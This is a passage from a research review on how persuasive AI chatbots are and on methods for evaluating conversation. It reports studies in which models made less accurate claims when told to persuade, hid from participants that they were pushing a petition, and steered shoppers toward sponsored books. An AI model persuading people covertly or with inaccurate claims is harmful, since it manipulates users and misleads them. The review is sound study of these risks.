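| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues describe the ranking as stable, with Claude at the top, Grok at the bottom and the other two close together in between. The first experiment, with older versions of the other three models, gave a broadly similar order. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the most consistently persuasive model in the 2026 British studies. But the ranking is an average over the two prompts. GPT-5 came first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt, so a campaign that wrote its own instructions could easily see a different order. The estimates in the table have standard errors of 2 to 5 points, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. Neither these experiments nor the British ones included the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2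 Astra and Gemini 4.

### Do facts persuade best?

The GPT-5 result is surprising because the information prompt had been the most persuasive in the 2025 experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues had randomly given their models one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was only to be as persuasive as possible, while others called for methods such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The basic prompt had an effect of 8.3 points, and the information prompt had an effect of 10.6. Two methods psychologists and campaigners had thought promising, moral reframing and deep canvassing (a long, sympathetic exchange of personal experiences), were less persuasive than the basic prompt. On average, each additional factual claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

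Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt and found no overall benefit. The prompt helped Claude and Grok in both experiments but hurt the GPT models. GPT-4.1 fell from 17.1 to 12.7 points, and GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. On the full five-point scale, the information prompt did slightly better than the plain one on both issues in the first American experiment. Converted to a 100-point scale, the differences are about 1.3 points on the minimum wage and 0.6 on tuition, compared with 2.3 in the British research. So part of the disagreement may come from counting only people who changed sides. But the drop for GPT-4.1 appears on both measures, so the choice of measure can't explain it.

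GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were most persuasive with the information prompt in 2025, so the explanation also isn't simply that facts don't work for GPT models. An instruction to use facts may help a model that would otherwise use too few, but make one that already persuades well in another way less persuasive.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person phone their state representative, were associated with the largest changes of opinion, and GPT-5 used them unusually often with the plain prompt. Citing sources and numbers had almost no relationship with opinion change. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest phoning a representative when the person already seems convinced, so the call to action may be a result of persuasion as much as a cause. The British evidence on facts is stronger evidence of causation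 because the researchers assigned the prompts at random.

### Persuasive claims and accurate ones

If making many claims persuades people, it matters whether the claims are true. In the 2025 experiments, a model with web search checked 466,769 claims. On a sample, its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate (above 50 out of 100).

Accuracy fell under the most persuasive conditions. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with the information prompt and 78% with the other prompts. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points of persuasion.

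When the researchers deliberately made open models more persuasive, accuracy again fell, though both changes were smaller. They trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, then had the system generate at least 12 replies each turn and send the one with the largest predicted shift. This added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

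These results could mean that false claims are more persuasive, or that models make more mistakes when they have to make many claims. The evidence favours the second explanation. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, making more false claims was not associated with greater persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

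False claims did not reduce persuasion much either. In the 2026 studies, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same relationship with opinion change. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. Accuracy varied greatly between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders. Developers can therefore make a persuasive model more truthful, but these results give little reason to expect users to notice when a model makes false claims.

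### How long the effects last

The persuasion figures so far come from ratings made immediately after the conversation. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36–42% of the effect remained.

Their follow-up to the 2026 studies came after a much longer interval. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants, about two thirds of the total, rated the same policies again.

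| | Effect immediately afterwards | Effect 5–10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 |

After ten months, AI kept 14% of its original effect and the human persuaders kept 5%. AI's remaining effect was small but statistically significant, while the human persuaders' was not statistically distinguishable from zero. These shares are too uncertain to show that opinions formed in a conversation with an AI last longer than those formed with a human persuader. AI's remaining effect is still evidence against the idea that people only pretended to change their minds to please the researchers, since few would keep up the pretence for ten months.

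An effect of 2 points so long after a 14-minute conversation could still matter in a close vote, if a campaign could reach enough people. If a campaign talked to voters the week before an election, much more of the original effect would remain when they voted. Neither study tested whether repeated conversations would add to the effect or only restore what had faded.

Durability may also depend on the kind of belief. Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which a conversation with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. A conspiracy theory rests on factual claims that a chatbot can refute, and people may hear few new arguments for it afterwards, whereas they hear new arguments about taxes or immigration all the time.

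### Can simulated listeners replace people?

Experiments of this kind are slow and expensive, so many researchers have language models play the listeners. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these simulated listeners change their minds as people do.

In one study, people talked to GPT-5 and rated their belief after each of its messages, not just at the beginning and end. About half barely changed their belief. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then moved partway back, so the average change described few people well. GPT-5 was persuasive in both text and audio, but the samples were small, with 24 people in the audio group and 9 in the control group.

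Moore and colleagues then built three simulated listeners. The first was an ordinary language model instructed to play the part. The second also received a description of how the relevant beliefs fit together. The third kept track of its beliefs in a Bayesian network, which stores a probability for each belief and the links between beliefs. In the peat example, "peat bogs store a lot of carbon" might be linked to "peat compost should be banned". A language model splits the persuader's message into separate claims. Each claim raises or lowers the probabilities of the beliefs it concerns, and the change spreads along the links. A language model then writes a reply that fits the new probabilities.

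To test how easily the listeners changed their opinions, the researchers used a persuader that repeated one sentence every turn, saying either that the proposition was true or that it was false. Repetition moved the two language-model listeners about 8 and 10 points further on a 100-point scale than GPT-5's arguments did. In a conversation about internet censorship, the first listener's belief rose from 3 to 92 when the persuader repeated itself, but stayed at 3 when GPT-5 presented arguments. The network listener moved about 7 points less for repetition than for arguments.

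A researcher who relied on the wrong listener could therefore misjudge which persuader is best. Among five recent models and the repeated sentence, the sentence ranked second of six with the ordinary language-model listener, first with the one that had the extra description, and last with the network. Moore and colleagues did not test the repeated sentence on people. It seems very unlikely to beat Claude Opus 4.7 with a human listener, but the size of the simulators' error is unknown.

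The network is not yet a proven substitute for people either. A model judge scored its conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for the other two listeners. But when the researchers tested how well each listener predicted particular people's final beliefs, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for each of the others. The network may be better at resisting bad arguments without being noticeably better at predicting what a given person will think.

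Starting views are a problem for simulations too. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that every model tested failed to reproduce participants' views before the conversation. When the models had to guess those views, their changes of opinion differed significantly from people's. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers supplied participants' actual views. A simulation of several rounds is likely to become less accurate as it goes on, because only the first round can start from what real people said.

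## Measuring changes in what people do

Someone who rates a peat ban 20 points higher after talking to a chatbot may still not sign a petition for it, since changing a rating takes no effort. To find out whether a conversation affects behaviour, researchers have to give people a chance to act afterwards, preferably in a way that takes time, effort or money.

### Donating part of one's pay

*Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early dialogue task of this kind. It paired online workers for 1,017 text conversations and randomly assigned one person in each pair to try to convince the other to give part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children. After at least ten turns each, both privately entered the amount they wanted to give, from nothing to the whole payment. Of the people being persuaded, 54% gave something.

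The private entry matters because people often agree to things in conversation to be polite. Wang and colleagues examined 300 of the conversations in detail and found that 236 listeners had agreed to donate, but 88 of them gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had said. An evaluator who counted promises would have recorded all 236 as successes, even though over a third raised no money.

Unlike a rating, a donation shows that someone was willing to give something up, but it doesn't show why. The donor may have come to care more about the cause, may have cared all along, or may have felt awkward about refusing. A rating is the better measure of a changed opinion, so researchers studying both opinion and behaviour need both kinds of measure.

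The 54% is also not a treatment effect, because no comparison group decided without a persuader. Of the ten labelled strategies, only explaining how to donate was significantly associated with giving, and that association may not be causal, because people who had already decided to give may have asked how.

### Signing a real petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) added the missing control group and replaced the human persuader with AI. Its two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, involved 14,779 UK adults. Each participant talked to a model for about seven minutes. The control group discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling or antibiotics. In the other groups, the model tried, without revealing this aim, to get the participant to sign a real petition, for example on nuclear disarmament, facial recognition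 or the treatment of mother pigs.

Afterwards, participants said whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes could open the petition form, enter their first name, surname and email address, agree to receive updates from the campaigning organisation, and click to sign. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step. Some participants may have given false names, although skipping the form would have been easier.

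The table shows how much more people did after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one.

| Act | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directing charity money to the campaign's organisation over an alternative | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9 points | Not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that earned the organisation 3p a click | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

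The first experiment used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the second used GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also changed the prompts and some of the petitions, so the larger effect on signing in 2026 doesn't show that models had become more persuasive.

### Do the same conversations change opinions and prompt action?

Participants also rated their support for the petition before and after the conversation, so Hackenburg and colleagues could check whether the kinds of conversation that raised support most also produced the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 conditions, combining five models with three types of prompt. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across these conditions. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation across them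 was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

One of the eight strategies was the information prompt that had worked well in the earlier experiments on policy opinions. It was again among the best at raising support but the weakest at getting signatures, which it increased by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act added 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments added 20.6. The largest increase, 23.7 points, came from a combined prompt that described all the strategies and let the model choose among them.

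Self-reported learning followed the same pattern. Conditions in which people said they had learned more had much larger effects on support, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments, but not on signing, where the correlations were −0.15 and −0.16. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that changing someone's mind and getting them to act are distinct processes with different mechanisms.

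The correlations alone are weak evidence for that conclusion because there were so few conditions. The correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions has an approximate 95% confidence interval of −0.47 to 0.55. For the correlation of 0.18 across eight strategies, the interval is −0.60 to 0.78, which includes quite strong relationships.

The strategies' effects on signing were also close together. The best and worst differed by only 7.5 points, and the standard error of the signing rate for each group of about 1,000 people was up to 1.6 points. Random error of that size tends to pull a correlation towards zero, and it makes the order of the middle strategies unreliable. It doesn't account for all the differences, since a test across the eight strategies found more variation in signing than chance would explain. Effects on support varied much more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

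The choice of strategies probably also lowered the correlation. Most of them came from research on how to get people to act, and there is no obvious reason why a technique such as making a plan would change anyone's opinion of nuclear weapons. Eight strategies for arguing a case might have produced a higher correlation.

The result for the information prompt is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the order of all the conditions. In the first experiment, this prompt raised support almost three times as much as the randomly chosen prompts did, but it raised signing by about the same amount (12 points against 13). In the second experiment, it came last at getting signatures. If action simply followed opinion, it should have been among the best. These results are fairly good evidence that facts have no special advantage in getting signatures, and weaker evidence that they are worse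 than other methods.

### Supporters and everyone else

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions moved mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had. This may be because a good argument can turn an opponent of the peat ban into a weak supporter who is still unwilling to give an email address to sign. Someone who has wanted the ban for years may need only a reminder and a link.

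The pattern fits the distinction political scientists draw between persuasion and mobilisation, which means getting people who already agree to act. But a single psychological process could also explain it. A conversation might make everyone slightly more committed to the cause, which could raise the ratings of undecided people and be just enough to make people who already gave high ratings sign. The researchers checked whether supporters' ratings were already too close to the top of the seven-point scale to rise much, and found that this did not explain the pattern. That result counts against the simplest version of the single-process explanation. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

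Opinion and action may be related within a person even if they are not correlated across conditions, and the difference between supporters and others also shows why. For example, two chatbots might each talk to 100 people about the peat ban, with the first giving facts and the second explaining how to sign the petition.

| | Supporters after the conversation | Supporters who sign | Others who sign | Total signatures |
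|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives facts | 60 | 30 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 34 |
| Explains how to sign | 40 | 28 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 34 |

Many more people are supporters after talking to the first chatbot than after talking to the second, but each chatbot collects 34 signatures. With either chatbot, supporters are at least five times as likely to sign as everyone else, but comparing only the two chatbots would show no connection between opinion and signing. A campaign would be wrong to disregard opinions because of that comparison.

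The correlation across conditions is still the right one for comparing models rather than people, as when a developer wants to know which of two models is more likely to prompt political action. In the example, a developer relying on ratings would choose the first chatbot, although both are equally effective. That part of Hackenburg and colleagues' argument still holds, and it is a good reason to measure behaviour directly.

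### Evidence that opinions are a good guide

A much larger body of research points the other way. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared the effects of 22 kinds of message variation across 317 studies. The variations' relative effectiveness was "strikingly similar" whether the studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The review's main finding is that effects on attitudes and behaviour usually correspond, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite it among the evidence that they do not always do so.

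The review predates persuasive chatbots of this kind, and the usual pattern may not hold for them. When someone says they already agree, a chatbot can go straight to requesting a signature, which a fixed message can't do. Still, two experiments with eight petitions each are not enough to set aside 317 studies. It seems more likely that attitudes are often a useful guide to behaviour but sometimes fail, especially when one of the methods being compared is designed to prompt action.

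O'Keefe found intentions to be a particularly good guide. They can identify the better message even when they exaggerate how many people will act, as they did in the 2019 study, where 88 people agreed to donate and gave nothing. If half of those who promise to sign the peat petition later forget, the chatbot that gets more promises will still usually collect more signatures. This would fail if one chatbot were better at getting people to make promises they didn't mean.

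In the Gemini 3 Pro experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the model changed some beliefs on all three topics, but its effects on actions were mixed. On public policy, it made people more likely to sign a petition than the information cards did, but not significantly more likely to donate. In finance, it made people more likely to stake part of their bonus on the investment strategy they had chosen, but not more likely to ask to see an adviser. In health, it had no significant effect on either action tested.

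That study is less useful for testing whether opinion leads to action. The petitions and charities were fictitious, though participants didn't know this. More importantly, participants saw only a petition that matched their final opinion. Anyone Gemini failed to persuade could not sign the petition it favoured, so the design tied signing to opinion.

### AI against professional fundraisers

The fourth study in the experiments comparing AI with debaters and other expert persuaders was about donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and offered them the same pay and prizes as the canvassers in the opinion study. The canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After a text conversation, each of 2,888 participants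 could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

People who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more on average than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more, a difference of 14.7p between the AI and the canvassers. The paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective. That is correct for the two averages, but the ratio is much less certain than the difference because it depends on the control group, which had only 341 people. The canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference between the AI and the canvassers doesn't depend on the control group, and its range is narrower, from 11.3p to 18.1p.

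A fundraiser can increase the average donation by persuading more people to give or by persuading donors to give more. The AI did both. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher than with the canvassers, and the average gift among donors was 12.9p higher. To see how these differences combine, suppose that 75% of the people who talked to a canvasser gave an average of 70p. The second row of the table adds the differences from the study to these figures.

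| | Share who gave | Average gift among donors | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassers (hypothetical) | 75% | 70p | 52.5p |
| AI | 81% | 82.9p | 67.1p |

In this example, larger gifts account for about 10p of the AI's lead, and extra donors account for most of the rest. A charity might care about this distinction because 100 new donors it can contact again could be worth more than one larger collection.

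The figure for gifts among donors needs more caution than the other two. Random assignment makes the two groups as a whole comparable, but not the donors within them. The AI's donors may include reluctant people who would have given a canvasser nothing. If those people gave only a few pence, the 12.9p would understate how much the AI increased the gifts of more willing donors.

AI had already beaten professional canvassers at changing policy opinions, so the opinion test correctly predicted that AI would raise more money. This is only one comparison, and the AI had different instructions for the two tasks. But it suggests that opinion tests may predict behaviour more reliably for large differences between persuaders than for small differences between prompts.

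The AI was told to use facts, but no other AI strategy was tested on donations, so the study doesn't show whether facts help to prompt action. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven methods of persuasion they were asked about, with the largest gap in helping them plan how to act. People who have just decided to give may rate everything about the conversation more highly, so these ratings are a poor guide to what worked.

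As in the opinion studies, the canvassers had to communicate by text rather than in person. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and chose again how much to donate. By then, the effects of both the AI and the canvassers were no longer detectable.

### What the acts cost

Signing a petition takes a minute or two, and the donations came out of bonuses that participants had just received. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) describes small donations as helpful behaviour that demands little of people, far less than long-term volunteering. In its two experiments, people read short appeals and then divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six charities. Appeals by GPT-4.5 raised significantly more than those by human writers, but the difference was small even with so little money at stake.

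The petition experiments offer slight evidence that effort matters. Only the clicking task required sustained work, and the extra 2.3 clicks were worth about 7p to the organisation. That effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded the petition on child poverty.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes a shopping experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. The chatbots included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. When a chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when it also tried to persuade them.

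Participants could then exchange their book for one dollar, and between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book. Persuasion had a large effect on which free book people took, but no significant effect on whether they kept it. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of real conviction, because people who had been steered towards a book valued it as much as others valued theirs. That is reasonable, but most people in every group preferred the dollar, so the choice of book can't have mattered much to them.

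In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, which involved a larger sum, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. People who discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 found the advice far more convincing than those who discussed it with another participant. Yet the ChatGPT group planned to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was significant.

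The study shows that people can find an adviser convincing without changing their plans. It doesn't show that AI persuasion fails when more money is involved, because ChatGPT had been asked to advise, not to raise money. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. The cost was also less than it appears, since only a lottery winner would have to pay.

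None of these experiments tested an act with serious consequences, such as getting vaccinated, making a regular donation or changing a vote. They also did not include the flagship models of autumn 2026. Like the opinion studies, they all relied on paid participants, but finding an audience may be easier when the aim is to prompt action than when it is to change minds. The people most likely to sign were those who already agreed, and a campaign can often reach them through its own mailing list.

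## Judging conversation that has no task

Researchers can judge a campaign by counting signatures or donations, but a friendly chat about a new town produces nothing to count, so they first have to decide what would make it good. They may want every reply to make sense, or the conversation to be interesting enough that the person would like more of it. Some look at whether the system seems human. Since the goal of open-domain conversation is the relationship between the speakers, researchers could also measure whether that improves, but this might take months.

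These standards can lead to different verdicts on the same reply. Suppose the garden-centre customer says they like the town, but they don't know anyone yet and the evenings are long. The table lists plausible verdicts on three replies the assistant could send.

| Reply | Makes sense | Specific | Makes the customer want to chat more | Seems human | Helps the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds difficult. Moving is a big change." | Yes | No | No | Not very | A little |
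| "I talked to my tomatoes for my whole first summer here." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A little |
| "The allotment society meets on Thursdays and always needs people." | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not | Fairly | Yes |

The reply about tomatoes does best on most of these standards, even though the assistant has never grown tomatoes. The reply about the allotment society is probably the kindest, but a developer who measured how long people kept chatting might rank it last, because the customer could end the chat to look up the society.

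### Counting shared words

Researchers first borrowed measures from machine translation that count the words a system's reply shares with a reply written by a person. These measures work tolerably well for translation, because two good translations of a sentence usually have many words in common. But two good replies to the same message often share almost none, and *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) gives the question "What are you doing tonight?" as an example.

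Suppose the person answered "I'm going to the cinema with my sister". The reply "Staying in with a book" shares one of that answer's eight words, while "I'm going to the sister with my cinema" shares all eight. A measure that counted pairs of neighbouring words would penalise the nonsense a little but still score it above the reply about the book.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) tested such measures against human judgements. The scores correlated very weakly with people's opinions of replies on Twitter, and not at all with their opinions of replies in technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system.

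### Sensible and specific replies

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), which introduced Google's chatbot Meena, replaced the comparison with two questions. Raters say whether each reply makes sense in context and, if it does, whether it is specific to that context. A reply that makes no sense automatically counts as not specific. The chatbot's score is the average of the two percentages:

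sensibleness and specificity average = (% sensible + % specific) / 2

If a chatbot gives ten replies, of which eight make sense and five are also specific, it scores (80 + 50) / 2 = 65%. The question about specificity is meant to stop chatbots from scoring well with safe, vague replies. A program called GenericBot, which gave only stock replies, made sense 70% of the time but was never specific, so it scored 35%. People scored 86%, and the full version of Meena scored 79%.

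The test has a static version, in which every chatbot continues the same set of conversations, and an interactive version, in which people chat with it freely. The static version makes chatbots easier to compare, while the interactive one can show how a chatbot handles the consequences of its own earlier replies.

Averaging the two percentages hides some large differences. A chatbot that makes sense 90% of the time and is specific 40% of the time scores 65%, and so does one that scores 65% on both. The second doesn't make sense in more than a third of its replies, which most people would find much more annoying than bland replies. Scoring replies one at a time can also miss repetition, such as a chatbot telling the same sensible story twice.

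### Comparing whole conversations

To catch repetition, someone has to look at the whole conversation. Researchers often had people rate conversations on a scale of 1 to 5, but some raters are more generous than others, and the first chatbot they see affects how they score the next. ACUTE-Eval, the method that Li, Weston and Roller introduced, keeps the whole conversation and replaces the scale with a choice:

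1. Researchers collect conversations between people and each of two chatbots.
2. A rater sees one conversation from each chatbot side by side, with the chatbots' messages in colour and the people's in grey.
3. The rater answers one question, such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", and has to pick a side.
4. Researchers repeat this with many pairs and several raters, then test whether the winner's lead could be due to chance.

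Li, Weston and Roller tried 13 questions and kept those on which raters agreed most. On the question about a long conversation, 87.5% of raters gave the same answer, compared with 69.6% on the question of which speaker was more boring.

Those percentages came from only about 20 answers per question, all about one handpicked pair of conversations in which a poor chatbot kept repeating itself. So they are weak evidence that raters would agree about two good chatbots. The paper also acknowledges that raters can agree on an answer without understanding the question as the researchers meant it.

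The results also suggest that a chatbot's score relative to people depends heavily on who those people are and what they are doing. When raters chose which was more engaging, a person or the best of seven chatbots, they picked the person only 53% of the time, even though chatbots in 2019 were not nearly as good company as people usually are. The people in these conversations may not have been very good company either, because they were acting out a short list of personal traits in a brief exchange with a stranger.

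Collecting the conversations is expensive, although researchers can use each one in several comparisons, as *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) notes. Having each chatbot talk to itself is cheaper. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) used such self-chats to choose between some designs and reserved conversations with people for the final test. This division is sensible because self-chats don't test how a chatbot responds to a bored person.

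### Taking part and looking on

ACUTE-Eval's raters are onlookers who have to imagine talking to the chatbots. In the 2018 competition that supplied some of the conversations, participants rated how much they had enjoyed the chat. *Online vs Offline* (2024) compared the two kinds of rating for empathetic chatbots and found that onlookers' ratings did not reflect users' experience well and that onlookers agreed little with one another.

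Participants know whether they felt bored or comforted, which a transcript may not show. But they may also enjoy flattery that an onlooker would find embarrassing, or miss a contradiction that an onlooker would notice. Participants' ratings are better evidence of whether people like talking to a chatbot, and onlookers' ratings are better evidence of whether it is consistent.

*When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), a pilot study, gives an example of an outside rating missing how a participant felt. Four people talked to a small robot that used Claude to write its replies and to rate the conversation from the transcript and, for most of them, photographs of their faces. One participant's rating of how strange the conversation felt rose from 2 to 5 over four turns, while Claude's stayed at 2. Participants' own ratings also differed by timing, with enjoyment averaging 3.92 when they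 rated each turn and 4.50 when they rated the conversation afterwards. These results are only illustrative because the pilot had so few participants.

### Can a model do the judging?

Model judges are a cheap way to rate conversations from the outside, but four studies disagree about how good they are. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) found judges unreliable on UPHELD, a collection of everyday dialogues by professional scriptwriters. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) found that even Claude Opus 4.5 matched people only modestly on some qualities. By contrast, *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 usually agreed with human experts. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) compared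 judges with the speakers' own reports.

| Study | What people assessed | Unit | Whose view counted as correct | Result for model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subasic and colleagues | Likeness to the scripted reply | One reply | Five recruited raters | Correlations of 0.15 to 0.40 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Intention, style, meaning and completeness | One reply | Human raters, on 50 samples | 0.34 for intention, 0.35 for style, above 0.5 for the others |
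| Züfle and colleagues | How well the conversation went | A conversation of 25 minutes or more | The two speakers | Correlations of at most 0.32 |
| Kim and colleagues | Whether a speaker kept to an assigned role | One speaker in a one-minute conversation | The majority of five experts | 89.3% agreement |

The last column mixes raw agreement with agreement corrected for chance, and the two can differ widely for the same judge. *ES-MemEval* (2026), a test of emotional-support chatbots, reports both for two versions of a system. The judge gave exactly the same score as people to 70% of the first version's dialogues and 86.7% of the second's. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.57 for the first version and only 0.19 for the second, where 1 is perfect. People had given the second version high marks almost every time, so a judge could match them by doing the same, even if it couldn't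 tell a better dialogue from a worse one.

This doesn't explain the high agreement in Kim and colleagues' study. The judge rated the speakers as keeping to their roles about 60% of the time, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have been right far less than 89.3% of the time. On the original scale of yes, partly and no, the judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the experts' ratings, well above the correlations in the other three studies.

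### What people were asked

Part of the explanation is that whether a speaker keeps to a role is a narrow question with evidence in the transcript. If a speaker playing a doctor asks about the patient's sore throat and suggests a treatment, the judge can point to those lines. Whether the doctor was pleasant to talk to is harder to judge from a transcript. Kim and colleagues state that their scores do not measure how well or naturally a model converses, so the 89.3% is not evidence that judges can assess that.

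UPHELD was also unusual in asking raters to compare a model's writing with a person's. It gave language models the beginning of a scripted dialogue and had them write the next turn. Raters saw the model's turn beside the scriptwriter's and scored how similar they were in content and style, and whether the model's turn was reasonable. The models used as judges mostly scored general qualities such as coherence and relevance, without a human reply for comparison.

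In one example, a customer is shopping for a truck. The scripted assistant recommends a popular truck and asks whether the customer has driven one. A language model instead asked about passengers, fuel, budget and what the truck was for. One rater gave the response the lowest mark for content and style and called it unreasonable. The list of questions was long, but a good salesperson might ask them.

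Even simple word counting did fairly well because the raters were scoring similarity. Its correlation with the content ratings was as high as 0.34, above three of the four model judges, and a measure of similarity in meaning reached 0.58. Such measures can be good at detecting whether two replies are alike even when they fail as tests of good conversation.

The judges did even worse when Subasic and colleagues gave them the raters' instructions, so the mismatch between the raters' question and the judges' can't be the whole problem. Combining several measures worked better. One combination reached 0.63 on content in UPHELD but scored only 0.23 on another collection of chatbot conversations. Another kind of combination did slightly worse on UPHELD but did well elsewhere.

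Most UPHELD dialogues also have a practical aim, such as planning a trip or following a recipe, which limits the number of good replies. When GPT-4o wrote two continuations of the same dialogue, it judged their content similar 93% of the time, compared with 74% for open-ended questions. GPT-4o's two answers may be more alike than two people's would be, but the dialogues plausibly do allow less variety than open-ended questions. Scoring a reply by its likeness to one human reply would be even less fair in a friendly chat.

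### When people disagree

A judge can't match human opinion closely when people disagree with each other. UPHELD's raters agreed only moderately, with an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.33. All five gave the same score to about a quarter of the replies. A judge using a five-point scale matched that score 63% of the time, compared with 34% when only two of the five raters agreed. A judge that answered yes or no was right 93% of the time on the unanimous cases, close to the 89.3% for role-keeping, though a two-way choice is easier to get right by chance.

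Model judges can agree with people more often than people agree with one another. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), human raters chose the more satisfying of two dialogues. Excluding ties, two raters agreed 65.1% of the time, while a rater and a model judge agreed 76.3% of the time.

This can happen if the judge usually picks the more popular dialogue. Suppose each rater picks the more popular one 77.5% of the time. Two raters then agree in 0.775² + 0.225² = 65% of cases, but a judge that always picks the more popular one agrees with each rater in 77.5%. The real judges were therefore close to the best possible result with raters who disagreed so often. They were much worse at recognising ties, which people reported in 22% of ratings and the two judges in 0.6% and 7.4%. Including ties lowered agreement between raters and judges to 59%.

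Narrower questions help people as well as judges. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), pairs of people who rated the naturalness and fluency of 12 practice consultations for medical students barely agreed. When a checklist was used for 67 consultations, the judge's agreement with people was moderate, at 0.41 out of 1, and rose to 0.85 on stations that involved only talking to a patient.

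But model judges sometimes agree with people on subjective questions. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports very high correlations between human and model judgements on every quality it tested, including coherence. So a good or bad result on one set of conversations is not enough to decide whether to trust a judge on another.

### What the speakers themselves reported

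Züfle and colleagues used the most relevant standard for enjoyment, the speakers' own answers. These came from CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 recorded conversations between strangers. After each conversation, the speakers answered questions about how much they had enjoyed it and how well it had gone. The researchers turned the answers into a score from 0 to 1. They had four open models, the largest with about 30 billion parameters, rate each conversation from the transcript or, for three of the models, the audio.

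Given one of the 91 most successful conversations and one of the 35 least successful, three of the four judge models scored the more successful one higher over 90% of the time. Always choosing the longer conversation was right 83.2% of the time, which makes the models' result less impressive.

Every judge scored below 70% on more ordinary pairs, and choosing the longer conversation scored 61.3%. These pairs matter more to a developer, who is usually comparing two decent chatbots rather than a very good one with a very bad one. Over 90% of the conversations fell into the middle group.

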